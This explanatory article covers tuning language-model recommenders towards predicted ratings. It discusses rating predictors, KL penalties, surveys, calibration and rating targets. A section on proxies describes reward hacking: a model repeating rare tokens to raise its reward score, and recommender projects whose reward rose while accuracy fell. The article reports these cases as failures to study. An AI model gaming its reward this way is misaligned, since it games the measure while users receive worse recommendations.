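# Tuning language-model recommenders towards a target predicted rating, and what goes wrong

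## Background: ratings, recommenders and stand-ins for satisfaction

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person when the catalogue is too large for anyone to browse. Shops, music services, news sites and video platforms use them. In 2015, Netflix's recommender influenced about 80% of the hours that members streamed, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). A typical member lost interest after looking at 10 to 20 titles for 60 to 90 seconds in total, so the recommender had little time to work.

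Language models can now do this selecting. Developers can also train such a model further, using a second model that predicts how users would rate its selections, until the predicted ratings reach a chosen target. Reaching the target may not make users more satisfied, and explaining why requires ideas from both recommendation research and language-model training. An imaginary film service will illustrate these ideas. It has 5,000 films, which Joe and its other subscribers can rate from 1 to 5 stars.

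### Predicting the ratings that nobody gave

The service can lay out its ratings as a table, with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film. Nearly all the cells are empty, since nobody watches more than a small fraction of the catalogue. Netflix released such a table for the Netflix Prize, a public contest in rating prediction that ended in 2009. The table held about 100 million ratings from 480,189 users on 17,770 films, which filled 1.2% of the cells. If Joe has not rated a film, the service has to predict what Joe would think of it.

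Collaborative filtering predicts ratings from the behaviour of many users, without any information about what the films contain. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes two main families. Neighbourhood methods look for similar users. For example, if three people who share Joe's favourites all liked *Saving Private Ryan*, that film goes to the top of his list of recommendations. Latent factor models give every film and every user a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and estimate a rating from how well the two lists match.

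In their worked example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average user. A first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. The latent factors then add a term for Joe's own taste. Suppose there are only two factors, seriousness and spectacle, with values of 0.5 and 0.8 for *Titanic* and −0.4 and 0.5 for Joe's interest in them. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives (0.5 × −0.4) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2, which raises the predicted rating to 4.1. Training finds all these numbers by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, with a penalty on large values to keep the model from fitting the few known ratings too closely.

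Very little of that 4.1 reflects how well the film suits Joe. The average and the film's general appeal, which are the same for every subscriber, account for 4.2 stars. Koren and colleagues note that much of the variation in real ratings likewise comes from such general tendencies of users and items. A model of this sort also has no ratings to learn from when a film or subscriber is new, which is known as the cold-start problem.

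Star ratings are explicit feedback, because the user states an opinion. Plays, purchases and clicks are implicit feedback, which is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that such data contain no direct statement of preference and little evidence of what people dislike. If Joe never played a film, he may have expected to hate it or never noticed it. A model trained on behaviour gives a predicted preference score, which measures how strongly the model favours an item for a user and need not be on a star scale. Researchers often test such models by hiding the last item in each user's history and checking whether the model recommends it. The hit rate at 10 is the share of test users whose hidden item is among the ten recommended.

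The industry moved from star ratings to behaviour fairly early. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* that collaborative filtering dates from the 1990s and that latent factor models became prominent after the Netflix Prize. Once Netflix was streaming films instead of posting DVDs, it could observe what members played and what they skipped. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the company had learned from this much better ways to help people than focusing on high predicted star ratings. Netflix now tells its members that it predicts what they are most likely to watch, based on what they start, what they finish and how they rate it. Neural networks took over much of the modelling in the 2010s, and language models followed. By November 2026, reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score, was standard practice for language models that recommend,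 according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*. They list ten systems that use it or a related preference-based method, from the shopping sites Taobao, Tmall and JD, the image-sharing site Pinterest and the video platform Kuaishou.

### Three jobs for a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or another symbol in the model's vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A recommender can use this ability in three different ways.

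A language model can predict a rating when given a prompt containing a user's history and the title of a film. It returns a number of stars. A closely related task is to predict whether the user will click. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some of the models did this by assigning probabilities to "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" became the predicted preference score.

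A language model can recommend a film by outputting its identifier. The identifier can be the title, but many recent systems use short codes. Chen and colleagues give each item three codes, each with 256 possible values, and derive them from the item's description so that similar items start with the same codes. The model generates the codes in order, and the software blocks any sequence that does not belong to a real item. If the three codes of *Titanic* have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the model recommends *Titanic* with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

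A language model can also write text. Korikov and Sanner (2024), in *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation*, cover explanations of why a film suits a user and conversations in which the user refines a request. Hou and colleagues add item descriptions and new items that exist in no catalogue. A model that only outputs identifiers can at worst choose a bad film for Joe, but one that writes can also describe a mediocre film as a masterpiece or invent facts about it, a risk that Korikov and Sanner raise for language models in general.

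Language-model recommenders are language models that choose items or write about them. The rating predictor used to evaluate them may also be a language model, but an ordinary collaborative filter can work just as well.

Korikov and Sanner report that untuned language models generally do worse than collaborative filtering that has enough data, and are competitive mainly where data are scarce. Liu and colleagues found that tuned models outperformed conventional recommenders by up to 170% on a score that rewards placing the right next item high in a list of ten. They also found, in early 2025, that the models were too slow for real-time use, but the systems now running at large platforms have made that finding out of date.

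### Imitation, reward and the leash

Two kinds of training turn a general language model into a recommender, usually one after the other.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the choices in a log. Suppose Joe next watched *Titanic*, to which the model gave a probability of 0.1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which is about 1.6 at a probability of 0.2. Repeated over millions of logged choices, this produces a model that recommends what similar users went on to watch. As Chen and colleagues observe, training raises the probability of the logged item and does not mark any item as wrong. It also ignores whether Joe enjoyed the film, unless the developers first remove low-rated films from the log. The resulting model is the starting model for what follows.

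In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a score, called the reward, for each one. Suppose the model proposes four films for Joe, and the rating predictor expects him to give them 4.6, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.3 stars, an average of 4.0. In a common form of the method, training makes the two films above the average more probable and the two below it less probable, with larger changes for films further from the average. Joe need not have watched any of the four, because the predictor can fill the empty cells of the ratings table. This makes predicted ratings useful, but it also leads to problems, because the reward comes from a learned model. In a video game, by contrast, the score is part of the game. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same substitution in language models trained on human preferences.

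Some developers add further stages between imitation and reinforcement learning. The pipeline in the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) adds a distillation stage, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. This stage is meant to restore general abilities, such as following instructions, that had weakened during the earlier training on recommendation data.

A model that chases reward can drift a long way from where it began. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. For each possible output, take the tuned model's probability and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and the starting model's; then add up the results:

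KL(tuned ‖ start) = Σ tuned(x) × ln( tuned(x) / start(x) )

If nothing has changed, the sum is zero. The KL penalty subtracts this sum, times a chosen weight, from the reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend film A or film B to Joe, and the predicted ratings are 4.5 for A and 3.5 for B. With a weight of 1, the results are as follows.

| Probability of A and B after tuning | Average predicted rating | KL divergence | Rating minus penalty |
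|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 60% and 40% | 4.10 | 0.02 | 4.08 |
| 73% and 27% | 4.23 | 0.11 | 4.12 |
| 90% and 10% | 4.40 | 0.37 | 4.03 |
| 100% and 0% | 4.50 | 0.69 | 3.81 |

Training would settle near a 73% probability of recommending film A. With a weight of 0.1 instead, that probability would rise above 99.99%. The penalty is greatest for shifting probability to outputs that were very unlikely under the starting model. If the tuned model gave half its probability to a film that the starting model would have recommended once in a thousand times, that film alone would add 3.1 to the divergence. The penalty depends only on how far the tuned model moves from the starting model, so it is the same for a change that Joe would welcome as for an equally large one that he would hate.

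### Proxies and how they fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. The film service wants satisfied subscribers but cannot measure satisfaction directly, so it trains its recommender on predicted ratings.

A decent proxy and the real goal usually improve together for a while. Suppose the recommended films have an average predicted rating of 3.9 before tuning, and the subscribers who watch them also give an average of 3.9. Halfway through training, the predicted rating has risen to 4.2 and the actual rating to 4.0. By the end, the predicted rating is 4.6 but the actual rating has fallen to 3.8. The tuned model would meet a target predicted rating of 4.5, but subscribers would be slightly worse off than at the start. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy score still brings a better real result.

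Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, though newcomers easily confuse the two. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised recommender may raise predicted ratings just as well for new subscribers as for old ones, because it has properly learned a task that was slightly wrong. He considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model. That seems right if training is pushed far enough, but how far is too far in a given case remains an open question.

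Reward hacking, a narrower term than over-optimisation, means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. In one of Lambert's examples, a language model repeats rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training makes them raise the score. On the film service, the predictor might overrate an obscure film with a single five-star rating for every user, and the tuned model would then recommend it to everyone. Over-optimisation can also happen without reward hacking, when a slightly inaccurate predictor gets too much influence.

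Published work on language-model recommenders contains signs of both, although the early evidence is thin. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier projects that took their reward from a collaborative filter's predicted preference scores rather than from star ratings. In MiniOneRec, accuracy fell, and its developers suspected reward hacking. In ReRe, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Li and colleagues add that neither project had isolated which part of the score was responsible.

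### From satisfaction to reward

Joe's satisfaction influences the rating he gives, the predictor estimates that rating, and the reward that training increases is based on the estimate. A mismatch can arise at each of these three steps.

Ratings are an unsteady record of satisfaction. Koren and colleagues mention a user who once gave an average film four stars and now gives it three, people who rate a film relative to others they rated recently, and accounts shared by members of a household who each rate films. Stars also don't always reflect what people want to watch on a given evening. In a post that appeared in KDnuggets' *Netflix Recommendations* (2012), Netflix warned that ranking by predicted rating alone can bring up titles that are too niche or unfamiliar, and can leave out ones that a member would want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. Designers also have to decide which rating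 to predict, whether stars or the answer to a survey question.

The service can check the predictor's errors only where a user has rated the item. Tuning makes these errors matter more than their average size suggests. If Joe would give two films 4.0 stars each, but the predicted ratings are 3.7 and 4.3, training favours the film with the overestimated rating.

Finally, the reward can differ from the predicted rating. If the service gives a reward of 1 for any film predicted at 4.0 stars or more and 0 otherwise, the model has no reason to prefer a film predicted at 4.9 to one predicted at 4.0. Any other term that developers add to the reward, including the KL penalty, moves it further from the prediction.

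Much of the recent research uses people's choices in place of star ratings. Chen and colleagues reward a model for naming the item that the user chose next. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Kuaishou, take the reward from a fixed teacher model that scores items. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, they give the imperfection of such signals as one reason why methods from other language-model training do not transfer easily. Because these experiments rely on choices, their results apply to a star-rating service only to the extent that its subscribers like what they choose to watch.

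## Choosing which rating to predict and building the predictor

The film service already collects stars, but it could instead predict thumbs, answers to an on-screen question or a score based on what people watch. The choice can change which film ranks higher. Suppose everyone who watches film A gives it 4 stars, while 80% of film B's viewers give it 5 and the other 20% give it 2. Film B has the higher average, 4.4 stars against 4.0. But if the service predicts the chance that a viewer will give at least 4 stars, film A ranks higher, with 100% against 80%.

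### Who answers, and what goes missing

Star ratings come from people who chose a film, watched it and then bothered to rate it, so the service learns little about films people avoid and nothing from subscribers who never rate. Stars also suit films better than short videos, since rating a ten-second clip could take nearly as long as watching it.

A thumb up or down takes less effort to give than a finer rating, but it doesn't distinguish a pleasant film from a favourite, and it hides how much people disagree. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of policies that might each get about 60% approval on a two-point scale, even though a finer scale would show very different spreads of opinion. Chat services also collect thumbs, and a later section covers what happened when OpenAI used them to train ChatGPT.

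Every user of a service produces behavioural data on every visit, without any effort, but this data is harder to interpret than explicit ratings. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services. Users clicked on or ordered 23.1% of the 4.2 million items they were shown. The dataset labels the other 76.9% "uninterested", regardless of why users passed them over.

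An in-feed survey puts a question next to what the person has just watched, at moments the company chooses. This can reach people who never press a like button. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that the developers of the research news service POPROX value surveys for that reason, but that very few of their readers completed the weekly ones. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which comes to less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

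A company could survey users more often, but users who are tired of surveys give worse answers. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) surveyed viewers of live streams. It tried showing the questionnaire with probabilities between 1% and 20% and settled on 5%.

### Surveys at Kuaishou, Meta and Pinterest

Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after they have watched for at least 7 seconds or reached the halfway point. This filters out snap judgements, but it also excludes most videos that users abandon at once, which are probably the ones they like least.

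To check that the survey answers were meaningful, Li, He and colleagues compared them with behaviour. Signals such as likes and viewing time were above users' own averages after videos they called satisfying, and below those averages after videos they called unsatisfying. This agreement gives the answers some support, though a survey that matched behaviour perfectly would add no information. The company then trained its ranking model on the answers, using a separate set of parameters so that the far larger volume of behavioural data would not outweigh them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

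Meta runs a similar system, the User True Interest Survey, on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Every day it asks users in some randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who replied, and groups the five possible ratings into two categories before training. A small model then estimates the probability that a given user is satisfied with a given video. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as how likely the user is to like or share the video, so a few thousand answers a day can be enough to train it.

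Before the survey model, Meta inferred users' interests from rules of thumb. Only 48.3% of the videos that those rules marked as matching a user's interests did match, according to the users. The survey model raised this share, known as precision, to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are still wrong. It also raised the share of matching videos that were correctly identified from 45.4% to 66.1%.

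In online tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common, low ones became 6.84% less common, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey improvements are the least surprising, because the model was built to raise those ratings. The rise in engagement is better evidence that people wanted the videos, though engagement has the weaknesses that led Meta to run a survey.

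Pinterest has also moved towards non-engagement signals from in-app surveys and people who label content by hand, as Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* describes. In one survey, users rate visual appeal from 1 to 5. Visual appeal is narrower than satisfaction, since a beautiful picture of a kitchen is no use to somebody looking for a recipe.

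### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to return to view more posts like the one they had just seen. The group collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Separately, they asked 58,872 times how well a video matched the user's interests and 76,263 times whether it had been worth the user's time. Unlike Kuaishou's questionnaire, these surveys could appear after any video, including ones the user had skipped.

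The researchers then trained a model to predict which users would return the next day, with and without their answer to each question as input. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen user who returned above a randomly chosen user who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information given to the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
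|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus match with interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with people the platform had little behavioural data on, for whom a survey adds the most information. But a question about returning is naturally suited to predicting returns, and a person might expect to come back to videos that were not worth the time. A company that cares about satisfaction may therefore prefer a question that predicts retention less well.

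Answers to the question about interests didn't clearly help predict who would return here, yet Meta reports better retention after building a model on a nearly identical question from its other survey. The two findings can both be right, because the first concerns whether a single answer predicts who will return, and the second concerns whether better videos over many sessions bring people back.

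Bakhshi and colleagues had to predict survey answers for live ranking because hardly any users have answered a question about any given video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two unlikely answers as negative, and discarded neutral answers, which had made the predictor worse. They moved videos up the ranking if the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, moved them down if it was below 0.38, and left the rest in place. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), while skips fell by 0.19%, reported content by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Using the predicted answers seems to have done more to remove bad videos than to bring people back, at least over two weeks.

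### Should anyone trust what people say?

The argument for surveys is that optimising purely for engagement can bring up clickbait and even harmful content, as Pinterest warns in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*. Bakhshi and colleagues also found little statistical overlap between survey answers about returning and the usual engagement signals, so the survey adds information that the logs lack.

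But few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. If heavy users answer 4% of surveys and occasional users 1%, heavy users will be overrepresented in the results. Counting each occasional user's answer four times restores the balance. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted answers this way, estimating each person's probability of replying from their age, region, time on the platform and activity. Such weighting can't correct for differences the company doesn't record. If annoyed people ignore surveys more often than contented people of the same age and habits, the weighted answers will still overstate satisfaction. Correction can still be worthwhile. *USM* (2024), a bias-corrected survey model, reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after its launch.

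A deeper objection is that what people say doesn't match what they do. How much this matters seems to depend on what they are asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested four ways of using people's stated priorities to predict which AI responses they would prefer. None was clearly better than a model that made the same predictions for everyone, which ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly.

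People do much better when asked about a particular item. MovieLens, a film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, asked members for over a year to predict how they would rate films they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed up the prompts that members answered and found 551 cases in which a member rated the film at least a day after predicting their rating. They excluded ratings that came sooner, many of them within half an hour, before anyone could have finished the film.

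The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predicted ratings and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding a member's guess about a film to the recommenders' other inputs cut the squared error by 26%, but adding the member's earlier guesses about other films made no detectable difference. To predict Joe's rating of *Titanic*, the service would therefore learn more by asking how much he expects to like it than by asking what he thinks of romances.

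This advantage disappeared on 238 older and more popular films, which the members had rated years before and then reported as unseen. On those films, the machines did as well as the members or better. There was also no statistically significant difference between the trained recommenders and the members at ranking two films for one member. Tuning a language model also requires scores for millions of recommendations, which no subscriber will supply by hand. People's guesses are therefore more useful for training and checking the rating predictor than for replacing it.

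### Two lists of numbers, or a language model

The latent factor model from the background section remains a serious candidate for the predictor. In symbols, the predicted rating is

r̂ = μ + b(user) + b(item) + p · q

The four terms are the same as in the earlier *Titanic* example: the overall average rating (3.7), Joe's and the film's usual departures from it (−0.3 and +0.5), and the dot product of their lists of numbers (0.2).

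The user's part of this model goes out of date quickly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu retrained their version each month on more than 30 million ratings, with 64 factors for each user and film. A user who joined after the monthly cut-off could enter a hundred ratings and the model would still have no factors for them. Holding the film factors fixed and recalculating the user's factors from everything they had rated so far raised the correlation with later ratings from 0.42 to 0.54. A film service that skips this step will underestimate how well a predictor that takes little compute can perform.

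The other candidate is a language model that predicts ratings from text. *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?* (Kang, Ni et al., 2023) describes two ways to get a rating from such a model. The first treats the five possible star ratings as classes. Training raises the probability of the class the user chose, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability. The second, called regression, replaces the model's final layer, which normally gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that gives a single number. Training then minimises the squared difference between that number and the user's rating.

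The two can disagree about the same person. Take these probabilities for Joe's rating of a new film:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 40% |

The five-class model predicts 5 stars, the most likely single value. Training a regression model on squared error pushes its predictions towards the average, which is 4.0. Training on absolute error pushes them towards the median, which is also 4 here. *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) used absolute error for most of its fine-tuned models.

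For tuning a recommender, the average rating is usually more useful than the most likely class. A five-class predictor might give 5 stars to all four films that the recommender proposes for Joe, and training would then not favor any of them. The developer can avoid such ties by averaging the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as in the calculation above. Keeping the five classes also preserves the difference between a film that everyone finds decent and one that people either love or hate, a difference that regression loses.

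Regression models often work on a scale from 0 to 1. In Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, the conversion is

scaled = (stars − 1) / 4, and back again, stars = 4 × scaled + 1

so 1 star becomes 0, 3 stars become 0.5 and 4 stars become 0.75. Dividing by 5 would be a mistake, since 1 star would become 0.2 and nothing would ever score 0. On MovieLens, where ratings start at half a star, the formula is (stars − 0.5) / 4.5. A scaled rating of 0.75 also means something different from a score of 0.75 from Meta's survey model. The first is a prediction of 4 stars and the second is a 75% chance that the user is satisfied. A target set on one scale means nothing on the other.

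### Measuring the error

Two measures of error dominate the literature. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the miss. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |predicted − actual|

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (predicted − actual)² ]

If a predictor is off by half a star on each of four films, its mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are both 0.5. If it is exactly right on three and off by two stars on the fourth, the MAE is still 0.5 but the RMSE is 1.0. The choice of measure can therefore decide which model looks better. In the 2023 experiments by Kang and colleagues on a million MovieLens ratings, one small language model did better with regression than with five-class classification by RMSE (0.919 against 1.011), but worse by MAE (0.709 against 0.681).

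Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The untuned models of the time, including an early ChatGPT, did roughly as well as predicting each film's average rating. Fine-tuning lowered the RMSE to 0.898, compared with 0.955 for matrix factorisation, the standard latent factor method, and 0.885 for a purpose-built neural network with the same information.

By 2025, untuned models had become more useful, particularly when given users' reviews. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models five past ratings by each user, with or without the accompanying reviews. The reviews improved the ranking of predicted ratings in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. For OpenAI's o3, they reduced the RMSE on films by 13%, and o3 then beat both matrix factorisation and the user's own average. Matrix factorisation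 was at a disadvantage, though, because it had only a small table of ratings to learn from. On books and recipes, where most ratings were close to the maximum, the language models did worse than the user's average.

The researchers also found that reviews of particular items were more effective than general descriptions of taste. This fits the MovieLens result, although here language models had written the general descriptions by summarising the reviews.

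Fine-tuning does not reliably reduce the error either. In *ITDR* (2025), it reduced one model's RMSE on MovieLens from 1.147 to 1.034 but increased another's from 1.011 to 1.088. In September 2026, Mamie and van den Bergh reproduced an earlier system that turns a user's reviews into a written profile, and matrix factorisation still had the lower RMSE, at 0.925 against the language model's 0.952 on Amazon film ratings and 0.786 against 0.809 on TripAdvisor. None of these comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026, which may well do better. For now, a service has a strong reason to pay for a language model if it has reviews but few ratings, but not if it already has plenty of ratings.

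### A good score with hardly any taste

Mamie and van den Bergh also tested whether their language model had learned anything about individual taste. It had mostly learned which films tend to get high ratings and which users tend to give them. When it rated 24 items for each of 25 user profiles, about 36% of the variation in its predicted ratings came from the item regardless of the user, and 49% came from the profile regardless of the item. Only 16% came from the match between the two, and that fell to 4% when the model was given titles without descriptions.

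They then rewrote a profile, replacing a taste for romantic comedies with one for crime and mystery. Predicted ratings rose a little for everything. Crime films gained slightly more than romances, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In another test, each model ranked one item that a user had liked alongside 99 that the user had never interacted with. The score measures how high the model placed the liked item, where 100% means it always came first and 50% is chance.

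| Model | Trained to predict | Average position of the right item |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Which items a user picks | 81% |
| Popularity, same for everyone | Nothing | 70% |
| Matrix factorisation | Ratings | 55% |
| Language model with titles | Ratings | 54% |
| Language model with titles and descriptions | Ratings | 51% |

The two kinds of matrix factorisation work similarly, so the training task probably explains most of the gap. Ratings cover only items that people chose, so a model trained on them gets no examples of Joe paired with a film he would not watch, and has little chance to learn to recognise a mismatch. The test favours popular items to some extent, since people are more likely to have come across them, and the language model was small. Even so, a predictor that does worse than a list of the most popular items is a poor basis for recommendations.

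This is a serious problem if such a predictor is used as a reward. The form of reinforcement learning described earlier compares the reward for each film proposed for Joe with the average reward for all the films proposed for him, so any bonus that applies equally to all of Joe's films cancels out. The remaining differences mostly reflect each film's general appeal, so training pushes the model towards recommending the same well-liked films to everybody.

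### RecRM-Bench

Zeng and colleagues built the RecRM-Bench benchmark from over a million Meituan records to train and test reward models for conversational recommenders. Its largest part, with 960,862 samples, is for predicting whether a user will respond to a list of recommendations. The labels are clicks and orders, so the scores are predicted preference scores, not predicted star ratings.

Without fine-tuning, large general-purpose models predicted clicks about as well as chance. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and others had AUCs between 45% and 52%. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached an AUC of 81% after fine-tuning on the benchmark's data. Its accuracy of 78% is much less informative because users clicked on nothing in 75% of the lists. If the test data had the same mix, always predicting no click would have been 75% accurate.

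The benchmark also covers whether a reply follows instructions, gets its facts right and suits the request. The developers combine these in a gated reward. A reply that breaks the instructions or invents a fact earns nothing. Other replies earn points for relevance, and predicted clicks and orders count only if the relevance is high enough. This order of priorities is sensible, but the gates depend on the accuracy of the models that apply them. The fact-checking model was right 71% of the time, in a dataset where 65% of replies contained no false statements, so approving every reply would have been right nearly that often.

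### Missing ratings, unsteady ratings and different scales

People watch what they expect to like, so the gaps in a ratings table are not random. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that MovieLens members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had guessed they would give 5 stars, and 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give 1 star. Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random. Most statistical methods would cope well if chance decided which ratings were missing.

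The effect on averages can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 films that Joe would give 5 stars and 1,000 that he would give 1, so his true average is 3.0. At these rates he would rate 102 of the first group and 6 of the second, and the observed average would be nearly 4.8. A predictor trained on those ratings would predict high ratings from Joe for almost any film.

A common correction weights each rating by one divided by its probability of appearing. Each of the 102 good ratings would count about 10 times and each of the 6 bad ones about 167 times, which brings the average back to 3.0. Six ratings then carry half of the total weight, so one unusual evening could change the average a lot. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu applied weights to 496 rated films, the result was about as precise as an unweighted sample of 170. They also had to leave out obscure films, which almost never got a rating, because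 no weight can make up for ratings that don't exist. The method also assumes that the measured characteristics account for who rates what. If Joe tends to rate films only when they surprise him, the weights will not correct for that.

People's ratings are also inconsistent. In 1,444 cases, MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. They gave exactly the same rating 49% of the time, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86. If tastes had not changed in between, about 14% of the variance in ratings would be noise. With a standard deviation of one star, even a perfect predictor would then have an RMSE of √0.14, or about 0.37 stars. Some of the disagreement must reflect real changes of mind, so the true figure is probably lower. The predictors above have errors two or three times as large, so noise explains only a small part of their error.

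A predictor that minimises squared error also avoids extremes. If half of the people like Joe give a film 5 stars and the other half give it 1, the safest prediction is 3, which will be wrong for all of them. This shrinkage towards the mean is right when information is scarce, but it makes the predicted ratings bunch together. When members were most certain of their guesses, which tended to be very high or very low, they were off by 0.48 stars on average, compared with 0.99 for matrix factorisation. If shrinkage means the predictor rarely goes above 4.3, a target of 4.5 may be reachable only through the predictor's mistakes.

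Finally, people use the rating scale differently. Giving the predictor each user's average rating removes much of the error without improving the recommendations, because it raises or lowers all of that user's predicted ratings together. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found something similar with AI responses. Weights fitted to each individual reduced the squared error in predicted ratings but did not detectably change which responses ranked first. A service that reports an average predicted rating should also keep the mix of users the same between reports. Otherwise it could get closer to its target by gaining subscribers who rate generously and losing those who rate harshly.

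### A calibration table

A predictor is well calibrated if films with a predicted rating of 4.0 get about 4.0 on average, and the same holds at every other point on the scale. To check this, the film service can keep 1,000 ratings out of the training data, group them by predicted rating, and compare the average predicted and actual ratings in each group.

| Predicted rating | Number of ratings | Average predicted | Average actual | Actual minus predicted |
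|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.0 | 200 | 2.6 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 300 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +0.1 |
| 3.5 to 3.9 | 300 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 4.0 to 4.4 | 150 | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| 4.5 and above | 50 | 4.7 | 4.0 | −0.7 |

Over all 1,000 ratings, the average predicted rating is 3.46, close to the average actual rating of 3.48. But a recommender picks from the bottom row, where the predictor is 0.7 stars too high. The service could correct the figures by reporting 4.0 whenever the predictor gives 4.7. That would make its reports more accurate but would not improve its choices, since films in the bottom row are no better than films in the row above.

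MovieLens had a similar problem. Films that it predicted at 5 stars later averaged 3.8, and those at 4.5 stars averaged 4.0. Members' own guesses were more accurate: films they expected to give 5 stars averaged 4.5, and those they expected to give 3 averaged 3.1. The correlation between MovieLens's predictions and later ratings was only 0.21 for films from the hundred it ranked highest for a member, compared with 0.54 in a broader sample. The 0.54 figure is based on just 60 films. Some of this difference is expected because predicted ratings vary little within the top hundred, but a recommender still has to choose among those films.

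The service needs to check both calibration and ordering, because a predictor that gave 3.48 to every film for every subscriber would be almost perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 ratings but useless for ranking films. It needs to run both checks on the kind of films that the recommender is likely to propose, and repeat them after tuning, because tuning favours films with overestimated ratings.

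## Setting the target on the rating scale

The goal "reach 4 stars" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what has to reach 4. Suppose the film service tunes three models, and subscribers rate the recommended films as follows.

| Model | Ratings | Average | Share at 4 or above | Share at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All fours | 4.0 | 100% | 0% |
| B | Half fives, half threes | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
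| C | 75% fives, 25% ones | 4.0 | 75% | 75% |

A target for the average rating scores the three models equally. A target for the share of ratings at 4 or above favours model A, and a target for the share of fives favours model C, even though a quarter of its recommendations are awful. The best choice depends on how much harm a bad recommendation does. A one-star film can spoil an evening, so the film service would probably choose model A. On a feed of short videos, where people swipe past a bad clip within seconds, model C may well be the best.

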